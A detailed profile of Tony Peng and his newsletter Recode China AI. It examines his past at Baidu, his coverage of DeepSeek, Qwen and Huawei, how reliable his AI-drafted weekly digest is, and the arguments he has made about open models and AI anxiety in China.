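# Tony Peng, author of the newsletter Recode China AI

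## Who is Tony Peng, and how did he come to write about Chinese AI?

Tony Peng writes Recode China AI, an English-language newsletter about Chinese AI companies, the models they build and the policies that govern them. He publishes it on Substack, a platform for free and paid email newsletters. By his own account, he used to report on AI and also ran global communications for Baidu, the Chinese search company that makes the ERNIE family of AI models. He was still publishing the newsletter in October 2026.

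Most public information about Peng's career comes from one sentence he wrote. Reletter's *Recode China AI*, an entry in a commercial newsletter directory, reproduces it. In it, Peng describes himself as an "ex-Baidu Global Head of Comms and a former AI reporter" who has watched the field for a long time and concentrates on China. He doesn't give dates, name the outlet he reported for, or say which job came first. If he listed his latest job first, as people usually do, he went from journalism to Baidu and then to the newsletter.

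Peng's archive for 20 January to 17 June 2025 lists twelve issues under his name, and eight of the headlines mention DeepSeek, the Chinese startup whose R1 model drew worldwide attention that winter. One of the eight is a translation of the first public interview with DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, originally published in May 2023. In other issues, Peng wrote up the views of MiniMax's chief executive on why more users don't necessarily make for better models, and asked whether Manus, a Chinese AI agent, was a breakthrough or a wrapper around an American model. Readers who don't know Chinese would struggle to get at much of this directly. Peng makes it accessible to them, and both of his earlier jobs look like decent training for that.

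### The reporting years

Peng is said to have done his reporting at Synced, the English-language brand of Jiqizhixin (机器之心), a Chinese outlet that covers AI. This fits his description of himself but remains unconfirmed. A signed article or staff biography would be much better evidence.

Synced called itself a review of AI technology and industry, and it wrote for people who wanted both research and business news. Its Chinese parent, Jiqizhixin, carried Synced's English weekly on its own site. The edition for 20 to 26 October 2018 led with a dispute over peer review at the big machine learning conferences (Synced, 2018). It also covered the NIPS conference's decision to keep its name after a poll of researchers, Fei-Fei Li's appointment as co-director of a new AI initiative at Stanford, and a Google tool that speeds up image labeling. The only item clearly about China was Tencent's release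 of a dataset covering eight million Chinese words and phrases.

China got much fuller treatment in a separate part of the site, where Synced promised "real-time updates of China's machine intelligence research and industry." Most of the items there date from 2017. They include:

- a $460 million funding round for Megvii, a computer vision company
- new AI processors from the chip startup Cambricon
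- Google's plan to open a research lab in Beijing
- a voice system from Alibaba and its partners for buying subway tickets in Shanghai, where a rider names a destination and the machine finds the nearest station
- an interview with the director of Tencent's AI lab about its strategy and research

This is recognizably the same beat as in the newsletter's 2025 headlines. The coverage is of companies, chips, funding rounds and research releases, explained in English for people who don't follow the Chinese press.

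Synced also covered Baidu regularly. It reported on the company's developer conference in July 2017, its attempt to build a large dataset for conversational AI, and its hiring of three senior scientists along with the launch of two research labs. It also quoted Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, calling the internet "just an appetizer" and AI the real entrée. If Peng did work at Synced, he moved from an outlet that covered Baidu to Baidu itself. Reporters often make that kind of move, and it wouldn't be damning. It would mean that his relationship with the company predates his job there, and that he has seen its announcements from outside and inside the company.

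None of these items carries a byline, so none can be credited to Peng. Synced also showed no author for "OpenAI Founder: Short-Term AGI Is a Serious Possibility," an article it filed under the name of OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly a machine with human-level ability in every area. The article opens optimistically, with the prospect that AGI might end poverty, cure diseases and "build a utopia." A guess that Peng wrote it would be a poor basis for any claim about how his thinking on advanced AI has changed.

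### The Baidu job

"Comms" is short for communications, which means dealing with the press, preparing announcements, and giving the company's version of events. Peng doesn't describe his duties. Going by the title alone, "global" at a Chinese company most likely refers to audiences outside China, so the job would be to explain Baidu to foreign reporters.

Fortune (2024) identified Qu Jing as Baidu's head of public relations in May 2024, so Peng's title doesn't mean he ran the whole department at that time. Either he ran only the international side then, or he held the post at some other time. Without dates for his post, it's unclear which.

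Speaking for Baidu to the outside world was difficult in these years. The company was the first of China's big technology firms to launch a chatbot modeled on ChatGPT, but it then lost the lead. Chatbots from ByteDance and Moonshot AI overtook it in popularity, while developers around the world paid more attention to Alibaba's Qwen models and then to DeepSeek (Fortune, 2025). When Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 in March 2025, it said the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at text generation, citing several industry benchmarks. A newsletter writer has to judge claims like that, which a communications department is there to promote.

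Peng now writes about those competitors, and ByteDance, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all appear in his headlines from the first half of 2025. His past at Baidu therefore matters for more than his occasional items about Baidu, since a former spokesman could be too kind to his old company or too hard on the firms that beat it. He could also know more than most about how these companies present themselves, which would help him cover them.

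### When the newsletter began

Peng doesn't say in his short description when or why he started Recode China AI. Reletter lists 187 issues in an entry that seems to date from about March 2026, judging by the recent posts it shows. At exactly one issue a week, that many would take a little over three and a half years, so he would have started roughly in the second half of 2022.

That estimate is shaky. Reletter lists the newsletter as weekly, but Peng hasn't always kept to that schedule. The twelve issues of early 2025 cover 21 weeks, with none between 7 April and 3 June. If he often published that slowly, he must have begun well before 2022. If he published in bursts at other times, or moved older writing into the archive, he could have begun later. The archive does show that he was publishing under his own name by 20 January 2025.

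Peng still publishes the newsletter, which now has its own web domain. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) covers the news of early October in a digest that an AI agent mostly drafts and he edits.

### Writing about a former employer

The newsletter's start date matters only because it would help establish whether Peng wrote it while Baidu was paying him. Settling that requires the dates of the first issue and his last day at Baidu, and his description of himself gives neither. The "ex-" in it shows that he had left by the time Reletter copied the line, around March 2026, but not where he worked a year earlier or in 2022.

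The 16 February 2025 issue is the obvious test of how Peng covers Baidu, because its headline refers to the company twice. He led with Apple partnering with Alibaba and Baidu on AI, followed with "ERNIE 4.5 Goes Open Source," about Baidu's own model, and finished with a research result in which a small model beat a much larger one at math.

Apple wanted a local partner to bring its iPhone AI features to China, and Baidu had looked like a candidate. Four days before Peng's issue, Fortune (2025) relayed a report by The Information that Apple had struggled to get Baidu's model working on its phones and was now considering competitors, Alibaba in particular. Baidu's shares fell as much as 3% in Hong Kong that day before recovering. Peng's headline presents Alibaba and Baidu as partners, with no hint of trouble. This is kinder to Baidu than the Fortune report, but it's thin evidence of favoritism,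 since the negotiations could easily have changed in four days and Peng did put Alibaba first.

The ERNIE item is more awkward, because Peng's present-tense headline of 16 February ran more than four months before Baidu began to open-source the models. In the industry's loose sense, open-sourcing a model means publishing its trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. Baidu didn't launch ERNIE 4.5 until March, when, according to Fortune, it was promising to open up its ERNIE models from 30 June. SiliconANGLE's *China's Baidu declares war on OpenAI and others* (2025) reported on 29 June that the company was starting a gradual release.

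A careful editor would have written "will go" in the February headline about Baidu's plan. Peng's newsletter now distinguishes plans from completed events. In the October 2026 digest, an item about the video company Kling choosing banks for a stock market listing ends with the caution that "this is a financing plan, not a completed listing."

Still, headline writers commonly put announcements in the present tense, and this one was newsworthy. Fortune called the change a major strategic shift for Baidu, prompted by DeepSeek's rise. SiliconANGLE cited experts who expected the release to push the industry from competing on performance into a price war. A writer with no connection to Baidu could easily have given it the same prominence and used the same sloppy verb.

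Peng's next headlines fit badly with the idea that he was promoting Baidu, his old company. In mid-March Baidu launched ERNIE 4.5 and a reasoning model, X1, and made its chatbot free for all users earlier than planned. A loyal former spokesman would be expected to publicize this, but no issue in Peng's archive has the launch in its headline. He published on 10 March about Manus and next on 31 March about Song-Chun Zhu, a computer scientist who thinks China's AI scene is more chaotic than it looks. Of the twelve issues from that half-year, only the February one has Baidu in its title. He may still have discussed the launch in the body of another issue, and not covering a company can also be a favor if the news about it is bad.

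Peng discloses his tie to Baidu at the start of his biography, ahead of his years in journalism, but someone who gets a single issue by email may never read that biography. The headline and subtitle of the February issue don't mention his job at Baidu, though a disclosure would ordinarily go in the text below them. How much readers needed one depends on when he left the company, and that date is missing. If he had already left, his biography covers most of what they needed to know, and a sentence beside the ERNIE item would have been courteous. If he still worked there, he was covering his employer's product and needed to tell readers so in the issue itself.

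## How does he produce the newsletter?

Peng writes essays, translations and technical explainers himself, and by September 2026 he was also publishing a weekly news digest that an AI agent mostly drafts. The digest should be judged separately because its quality depends on how carefully he checks the agent's drafts, while the quality of an essay depends on his own knowledge and sources.

### What he writes himself

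Peng's roundups used to be short. The 16 February 2025 issue, which included the Apple and ERNIE items, covered three stories. Readers who couldn't follow the news in Chinese got his selection from the week, but they couldn't tell what he had left out.

On 27 January 2025 Peng gave readers a primary source, a translation of Liang Wenfeng's first public interview, which he titled "The Deep Roots of DeepSeek." The Chinese outlet Waves had published the original on 23 May 2023. Liang must have founded DeepSeek at around that time, since Peng described the company as 20 months old in late February 2025.

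The timing was excellent because DeepSeek had just launched a free assistant and set off a global selloff in tech stocks, and hardly anyone abroad knew what its founder thought. According to *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, a news story on the investment firm Fidelity's site, Liang had given only two media interviews, both to Waves.

The writer Gwern hosts another English translation of what appears to be the interview Peng translated, Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). The interview covers money, staff, computing power and what kind of organization can produce new ideas. The translator notes that a quotation from the film director François Truffaut was impossible to confirm. With two versions, a reader who knows no Chinese can check one translation against the other, which is rarely possible with a summary of a Chinese article.

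For his explainer of 17 June 2025, Peng could work from a technical report that Huawei had already published in English, so language wasn't the obstacle. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes how to train a model with close to a trillion parameters on Ascend chips, the company's own AI processors. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that splits part of a model into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). Full training runs are expensive, so the team used simulations to compare possible designs before choosing one.

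Few people outside the field would read that report. Peng used his headline and subtitle to give the news that Huawei had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on more than 6,000 of its own chips, and that the model was comparable to DeepSeek's R1. The comparison with R1 calls for caution because it's a claim about quality, and neither the parameter count nor the number of chips supports it.

He later gave readers reason to be cautious about the chips too. In Recode China AI's *DeepSeek’s Next Move* (2026), Peng relayed a Financial Times report that DeepSeek had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed repeatedly and gone back to Nvidia for training. Both accounts can be true, since Huawei's engineers may well be able to train models on their own hardware even if an outside customer can't.

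That 2026 essay is also a good example of how Peng explains technology. He begins with press reports about V4, a DeepSeek model that wasn't out yet, then uses the company's research papers to guess at its design. His theme is sparsity, or using only a small part of a model at a time. He traces it through three generations of DeepSeek's designs, which went from 64 specialized experts with 6 in use per token, to 160 with 6, to 256 with 8. The share of experts in use fell from about 9% to about 3%.

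He is good at examples. He explains Engram, a memory system that DeepSeek described in January 2026, with the phrase "New York City." An ordinary model has to work out each time that the three words name one place, but a model with Engram can look it up.

He also makes at least one technical mistake. Peng writes that the computation needed for attention, the part of a model that compares each token with the others, grows exponentially with the length of the text. It actually grows with the square of the length, so doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. An engineer would catch the mistake and keep reading, but the general readers he writes for probably wouldn't notice it.

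Most of the facts in these essays come from other outlets or company papers, but some come from Peng's own reporting. When Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, resigned in March 2026, Peng published an essay the next day. Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* credits the Chinese outlet LatePost with the details of the resignation, then adds from "my source" that Lin hadn't yet left the company. One unnamed source is thin evidence, but few newsletter writers working from abroad could have done this reporting in a day.

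### The AI-drafted digest

Peng uses a different method for the China AI Weekly Digest, which he describes in a note at the top of *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (2026). The stories come from the newsfeed of a site called the China AI Index. The digest is "mostly compiled and drafted by an AI agent," and Peng then fact-checks and edits it. He printed the same note in October. He doesn't name the agent or say what his fact-checking involves, which could be anything from reading every linked article to looking over the draft for obvious mistakes.

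Judging by its links, the Index probably collects most of its stories automatically. The links to the South China Morning Post carry a tag for an RSS feed, a machine-readable list of an outlet's latest articles, and many others go through Google News.

Peng links to the Index without naming its owner, and it is unknown who runs it. Whoever runs it chooses the outlets, which determines what the agent can access. If Peng does, he controls the whole process from source list to final edit; otherwise, he depends on someone else's choices, which he may not be able to inspect.

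Two issues show how much material goes in:

| | 6–12 September 2026 | 4–10 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language stories | 204 | 68 |
| English-language stories | 89 | 64 |
| Editor picks | 4 | 0 |
| Total tracked | 297 | 132 |

Peng attributes the quiet October week to China's National Day holiday, which would explain why Chinese-language stories fell by two thirds and English-language ones by only a little over a quarter. Editor picks are a separate category in the total, which suggests that a person adds some stories by hand, but Peng doesn't say who the editor is.

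One person couldn't read 297 stories a week and still have time to write essays. The main gain is breadth, which shows most in the smaller items. In September, Peng listed six pieces of model news, three of them sourced entirely to Chinese-language outlets. One of the three, from the Chinese tech site Leiphone, reported that the American company Perplexity had built an agent product on Alibaba's Qwen3.8 instead of a US model. That would interest many people who don't read Leiphone.

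Peng's Chinese reading adds much less to the top of the digest. The three lead stories in September have nine links between them, all to Reuters, Bloomberg, the Financial Times and the South China Morning Post. These outlets publish in English, so a diligent reader could have assembled those items without Peng. October was better, because two of its three lead stories also cite Chinese outlets. Peng also notes that the Chinese press covered the agent company Manus's new funding more than anything else that week, which an English-only reader couldn't have known.

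Peng names the outlets, which helps readers check an item, but checking is still difficult. The links come at the end of a paragraph, so it's often unclear which outlet supports which claim. Peng also prints the names of Chinese outlets in Chinese characters, and their articles are in Chinese, so checking is hardest for readers who don't read Chinese, who most need the digest.

One September item shows the problem. It introduces NeoHorse, a model from Infinigence and Genesis Motion, as the first "Agent-Native" model to explore a form of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself. That would be important if it were true in any strong sense. Peng doesn't say who describes the model this way or what it does, and he links only to a Chinese article. He should have added two sentences of explanation or cut the item.

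Peng also says in his note that the agent uses "credible news outlets," but two of the six September model items cite only company accounts on X, those of Tencent's Hunyuan team and Ant Group's Ling team. A company's account is a fine source for the fact that it released something, but it isn't a news outlet, so Peng should say that the agent uses both.

Some items look as though the agent worked from little more than a headline. An October item about a former ByteDance intern's $200 million lab taking on Fei-Fei Li's World Labs leaves out the names of the intern and the lab. Another that month, about the first US outbound-investment fine, over a Chinese robotics AI deal, leaves out who has to pay and how much. Both items stay very close to the headline wording visible in their links. A feed of headlines and short summaries would produce items like these, though a paywall could too.

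Peng's digest can omit details even when they are in a source's headline. The link for an item on the chipmaker Biren shows that its shares fell 12% as it sought $510 million from investors. The digest gives the $510 million but not the fall, though investors' reaction to a share sale is surely part of the story. It also includes the line "the fundraising is the substantive development here." The editor should have caught this smooth, empty sentence, which is the kind language models write easily.

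The September issue has a clearer mistake in its biggest story. The lead item calls DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash "a new flagship model," but a later item describes it as the smallest in its family. "Flagship" normally means the top of the range, so a reader who saw only the lead would misunderstand what DeepSeek had released. The lead also states as fact that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a benchmark, while the later item presents its benchmark wins as DeepSeek's claim. The item on Anthropic's accusation mentions "the three Chinese labs" without introducing them, as if a sentence naming them had been cut.

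These items carry no corrections, and the September page lists its last modified date as 13 September, the day it came out. Peng may have corrected something in a later issue. Still, anyone reading the issue from top to bottom could have caught the flagship mistake without knowing Chinese or checking an outside source. That makes it hard to put much trust in the fact-checking of claims that are more difficult to verify.

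In places the editing looks careful. The October issue says the advertised improvements in a new video model "still deserve hands-on testing." It also compares reports on the size of DeepSeek's funding round. The lead gives a minimum of $12 billion, CNBC's sources up to $15 billion, and Chinese outlets about ¥100 billion. At the exchange rate in the September digest, ¥100 billion is roughly $15 billion, so the reports disagree less than the issue implies. But the comparison does show readers that the figure isn't settled.

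The digest is good for learning that something happened, but the details are in the linked articles. Readers should open the article before repeating a number or benchmark result from the digest.

### Output and readers

Reletter's page with the count of 187 issues dates from about 22 March 2026. It was still in circulation in May, when the true total was presumably higher.

The four latest issues on that page are all essays, three of them from March. A weekly digest would have appeared among them, so Peng most likely started it between late March and September. If so, almost all of the 187 issues came out before the agent took over the news roundup, and the difference between that figure and later totals would reflect automation more than how hard he was working.

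His own pace has been uneven. Seven of the twelve issues in the Peng archive for early 2025 came out between 20 January and 27 February, when DeepSeek was world news, and the eight-week gap came later that spring. An automated draft lets him send out the news even in a week when he has no essay ready. Both 2026 digests came out on a Sunday, the day after the week they cover ended.

The latest digest that can be confirmed is from 11 October 2026. It is unknown whether Peng continued the series through November and into December.

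Reletter lists the newsletter as "freemium," meaning that some of it is free and some is for paying subscribers. It doesn't give the price or say what paying subscribers get. Peng's archive page shows no subscriber count, and Reletter charges for its figures, so the size of his audience is unknown.

Likes give a rough idea of what readers prefer. The Liang translation had 30, the most of any issue in the early 2025 archive, and the Huawei explainer had 6. In 2026 an essay on Chinese people's anxiety about AI had 37 within a week, while the September and October digests had 7 and 6. People don't usually like a news summary, and the counts were taken at different times, so they are a poor measure of how many people read each issue. Still, readers seem to respond most to the writing Peng does himself.

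Other publications have used that writing at least twice. Michael Spencer invited him to write the V4 essay for the newsletter AI Supremacy, and Peng updated it for his own readers after it ran there. StratNews Global's *China* (2026), an article on AI anxiety, cites him for the view that people in China have mostly been optimistic about the technology. It introduces him as a former AI reporter but doesn't name his newsletter or mention Baidu, the part of his career most likely to affect his opinion.

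## What has he argued about Chinese AI and its risks?

Peng's most developed argument is that commercial pressure will make Chinese companies less willing to give their models away, and he thinks Alibaba is already under that pressure. He has also made a detailed forecast of DeepSeek's technology that proved fairly accurate. He has mostly reported other people's views on distillation and the state of Chinese research, and no stated position of his on AI safety can be found.

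### Open models and who pays for them

Peng made the argument about money in his March 2026 essay on Lin Junyang's resignation from Alibaba's Qwen team. According to Recode China AI, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 700 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Alibaba had released nearly 400 of them openly, and outside developers had built over 180,000 variants.

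Peng starts with the press's unconfirmed explanations for Lin's exit. Alibaba was splitting Lin's startup-like team into separate groups, which would reduce Lin's responsibilities. The company had also hired a researcher from Google DeepMind, Zhou Hao, and Lin reportedly didn't take the new arrangement well. Lin had moved into image generation, voice and robotics, where other Alibaba teams were already working. In January Lin had put China's chance of winning the AI race at under 20%, but Peng doubts this remark directly caused the exit.

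Under the heading "My Two Cents," Peng argues that Qwen suffered from its success. While Qwen was a side project, Alibaba could judge it by downloads and the number of variants people built. Once it was among the company's most valuable AI assets, management wanted revenue. ByteDance was taking cloud customers, and Alibaba had spent 3 billion yuan promoting its Qwen app over Chinese New Year without catching ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. The chips that serve the app's users are also unavailable to researchers.

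This is plausible, but it depends on Peng's claim that Qwen wasn't in trouble. He says companies usually reorganize teams that are, so something else must explain the departure. Yet he also describes three rivals challenging Qwen on benchmarks for six months and an app that trails its main competitor. An Alibaba executive could easily call that trouble. In that case the reorganization is ordinary management, and the tension between openness and profit explains less of it. Peng quotes a former Alibaba executive, Jia Yangqing, who also suspected such a tension but called the idea "pure speculation."

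Peng didn't expect Alibaba to close its models immediately, but he thought it would "almost certainly invest less" in open ones and that other Chinese labs would follow its lead. He writes that openness wins goodwill but "doesn't pay the bills," and cites the United States as a precedent, where almost every major lab has gradually moved toward closed models to pay for its infrastructure.

He sees DeepSeek as the main check on this. He argues that a weaker lab gains nothing by closing its model "when DeepSeek is giving it away." This is the best idea in the essay, but it only covers labs whose models are no better than DeepSeek's, because a lab with a clearly stronger model could still charge for it.

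The check also depends on DeepSeek not needing to make money. In September, Peng's digest relayed reports that DeepSeek had hired underwriters for a Shanghai listing and that a funding round valued it at about $74 billion. Investors who pay that price will want revenue, and if commercial pressure can push Alibaba away from open models, it could do the same to DeepSeek.

Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, was still promoting open source in October, when Peng's digest reported that he called it Europe's best opportunity in AI. But Peng's forecast was about Alibaba's spending on open models, and Tsai's comment doesn't show how much that was.

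### The DeepSeek V4 forecast

Peng's essay on DeepSeek's V4 model first ran in AI Supremacy, and his updated version came out around 2 March 2026, going by the dates on Reletter. He used press reports, research papers, and clues that developers had found in DeepSeek's public code.

His most technical prediction concerned a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, or mHC. In an ordinary deep network, each block adds its input back to its output, giving y = F(x) + x. This shortcut lets the training signal pass through many layers without fading. In 2024 ByteDance researchers proposed replacing the single shortcut with a richer set of connections between layers, but the signal can more easily explode or vanish when it has more routes. DeepSeek's version, mHC, limits how the routes can mix so that the total flow stays balanced. Recode China AI's comparison is a highway where cars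 change lanes while total traffic stays the same.

Peng also expected V4 to build on DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small "indexer" picks out the 2,048 most relevant tokens and the model attends only to those. The indexer learns by imitating full attention. He expected V4 to use Engram, the lookup memory, as well, and saw no reason why DeepSeek wouldn't adopt DualPath, a system that uses idle machines to load stored context. At best, DualPath roughly doubles the hardware's throughput.

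Four outside accounts help check these claims. EvoLink, a vendor's blog, dates the release to 24 April. NVIDIA gives the models' sizes and describes how they run on its chips, and *Primers • DeepSeek V4* explains the architecture. Liao, in *Inside DeepSeek’s Industrial Turn*, relays a report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr about V4 and Huawei. DeepSeek's own technical documents would be better evidence than any of these and could settle the points marked unconfirmed below.

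| What the essay led readers to expect | Whose claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release in the first week of March | General expectation, repeated by Peng | Wrong, by more than seven weeks |
| mHC | Peng | Right, according to *Primers • DeepSeek V4* |
| More development of sparse attention | Peng | Right; V4 combines two new compressed forms |
| Engram | Peng | Unconfirmed |
| DualPath | Peng | Unconfirmed |
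| Design suited to Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Peng, from code | Plausible; NVIDIA lists launch-day support |
| Closer ties to Huawei's chips | Press reports and Peng | Supported by Liao |
| Focus on coding and long texts | Reuters and The Information | Fits NVIDIA's description |
| Ability to generate pictures and video | Financial Times | Unconfirmed |
| A place among the best open models | Peng | Too vague to score |

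Peng was right about mHC, but this is less impressive than it looks, because DeepSeek had already published the paper and companies tend to use their own research. His broader prediction that DeepSeek would keep making its models sparser held up better. He had written about one model, but DeepSeek released two. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them at a time, or about 3%. The smaller, V4-Flash, uses under 5%, and its September successor uses at most 3%.

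Both chip predictions seem to have been true, though they may look contradictory. DeepSeek had reportedly given Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to V4, while the code pointed to work on Nvidia's newest hardware. V4 ran on Nvidia's Blackwell from the first day, and DeepSeek also adapted it to Huawei's Ascend 950PR and moved toward CANN, Huawei's alternative to Nvidia's CUDA software.

Peng's reasoning is weakest on pictures and video. He connects the Financial Times report to DeepSeek OCR 2, a model that reads complicated documents by following their meaning instead of scanning from the top left corner. But research on reading images is poor evidence that a company is about to generate them. By September, V4.1-Flash had "native visual understanding", which fits the research Peng described much better than it fits the newspaper's report.

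While people were waiting for DeepSeek's V4, Peng wrote that another shock like the one in early 2025 seemed "nearly impossible," because DeepSeek's success had spurred so many competitors.

### Distillation

DeepSeek's reputation also depends on how it trained its models. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a common way to make smaller models, but OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. In late January 2025, OpenAI said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025).

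Peng published an article about it on 2 February. He called the affair a "saga" in the headline and promised in the subtitle to discuss DeepSeek's "potential use of OpenAI outputs for training." The headline and subtitle don't show what evidence he weighed or which side, if either, he found more convincing.

He didn't offer one a year later either, when he returned to the subject in his V4 essay. OpenAI had repeated its charge on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February with accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Peng covers this in a few sentences, writing that both accusations "drew backlash from the AI community" because the accusers are themselves defendants in lawsuits over copyright and training data.

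He attributes that objection to the community and may or may not share it. It's a fair point about hypocrisy, but it has no bearing on whether DeepSeek did what its accusers allege. Peng gives no argument from the other side. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026) makes one. It accepts that distillation is widespread and good for competition, but names certain Chinese labs among its most prominent abusers.

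Peng also misses how the accusations affect his own argument. Immediately after discussing them, he credits DeepSeek with upending the belief that only a company spending hundreds of millions could build a frontier model. If DeepSeek trained its models partly on the output of OpenAI's, then OpenAI did some of that spending. DeepSeek's low cost would still be real, but it would be much weaker evidence of what it takes to reach the frontier from scratch. Distillation therefore matters for judging Chinese AI, whatever one thinks of OpenAI's terms.

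The September 2026 digest is even less useful as a guide to Peng's opinion, because an AI agent drafted most of it. One paragraph covers Anthropic's claim that Chinese labs had sent millions of user queries through Claude to collect training data. American officials called it "industrial-scale" theft, and Beijing rejected the charge and threatened retaliation. The paragraph rightly presents the claim as an allegation and takes no side.

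The item gives little context, though. Its headline calls the accusation "new," but it doesn't mention Anthropic's charge in February or that the White House had already used the phrase "industrial-scale" in April. The link to the South China Morning Post's story contains the word "secretly," which the digest leaves out. If the labs were sending their customers' requests to an American company without the customers' knowledge, those customers have grounds for complaint too.

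### Optimism, anxiety and hype

Around 16 March 2026, Peng published an essay on anxiety about AI in China, though he began by writing that people there are "generally regarded as optimistic about AI." He cited a survey in which 69% of people in China said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The New York Times had used the same figures in a 4 March article, which New Savanna's *The Chinese are optimistic about AI, no Doomers* (2026) quotes.

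The University of Melbourne led the survey, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, according to KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). But the results came out in 2025, before the anxiety Peng was writing about surged in early 2026. Respondents were also comparing AI's benefits with its risks, and someone who thinks AI is good on balance can still worry about their own job.

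Peng's opening doesn't explain why the anxiety is spreading. StratNews Global cites him only on the optimism and takes its explanations for the anxiety from other people. Searches for "AI anxiety" on WeChat climbed from mid-February and peaked above 2 million on 10 March, during a craze for OpenClaw, a tool that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, described a fear of falling behind. Another commentary pointed out that the well-paid AI jobs are few and hard to get. These may be Peng's reasons too, but they shouldn't be attributed to him without his own words.

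ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes the same change Peng noticed, pointing to Chinese search data and to several writers trying to name the mood. In KPMG's survey, 93% of Chinese employees said they intentionally used AI at work. When nearly everyone uses a tool, falling behind could be frightening, even though people usually take such high use as a sign of enthusiasm.

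A year earlier, on 31 March 2025, Peng covered a different complaint about China's AI boom, from Song-Chun Zhu, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence and a state-backed program to develop AGI. Peng's article translates Zhu as saying that China's AI "looks vibrant, but it's fundamentally chaotic." The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* translates the same Chinese phrase as "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance." The two translations are close enough to trust Peng's.

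Peng attributes the judgment to Zhu in both headline and subtitle and adds no comment of his own there. Zhu heads a state AGI program, so he has reason to care where attention and money go. But there were independent grounds for his warning. China Media Project describes how regulators had told online media to produce "positive propaganda" about Chinese achievements, an approach that rewards cheerleading over critical reporting. Peng ran Zhu's criticism amid a run of DeepSeek headlines, so he was at least willing to give readers a dissenting view.

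### Safety and regulation

Zhu warned about hype, and the people in the anxiety stories worried mostly about work and status. Neither concern is about advanced AI escaping human control or causing a catastrophe. No stated position from Peng can be found on that danger, on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), or on how governments should regulate AI. None of his twelve headlines from the first half of 2025 is about any of these subjects.

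The Qwen essay is about whether companies should keep releasing powerful models for anyone to download. It treats openness as a question of goodwill, revenue and competition, and doesn't discuss misuse. One might most expect him to raise safety in this essay, because a company can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them, and users can strip out the model's safeguards. The V4 essay doesn't discuss misuse either. It treats scarce chips as a constraint that DeepSeek's engineers have to work around, and takes no view on whether the United States should restrict chip sales to China.

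The digests carry some news about risk. In October, Peng's policy section included a report that hackers had used a Chinese AI agent tool to breach South Korean banks. The section opened by saying that agent security had moved from an abstract concern toward "concrete cases." An AI agent probably wrote that remark, which is a reasonable description of the week's news.

None of this means Peng is indifferent to safety or opposed to regulation. He may well have taken a position on them in one of his newsletter's many issues.
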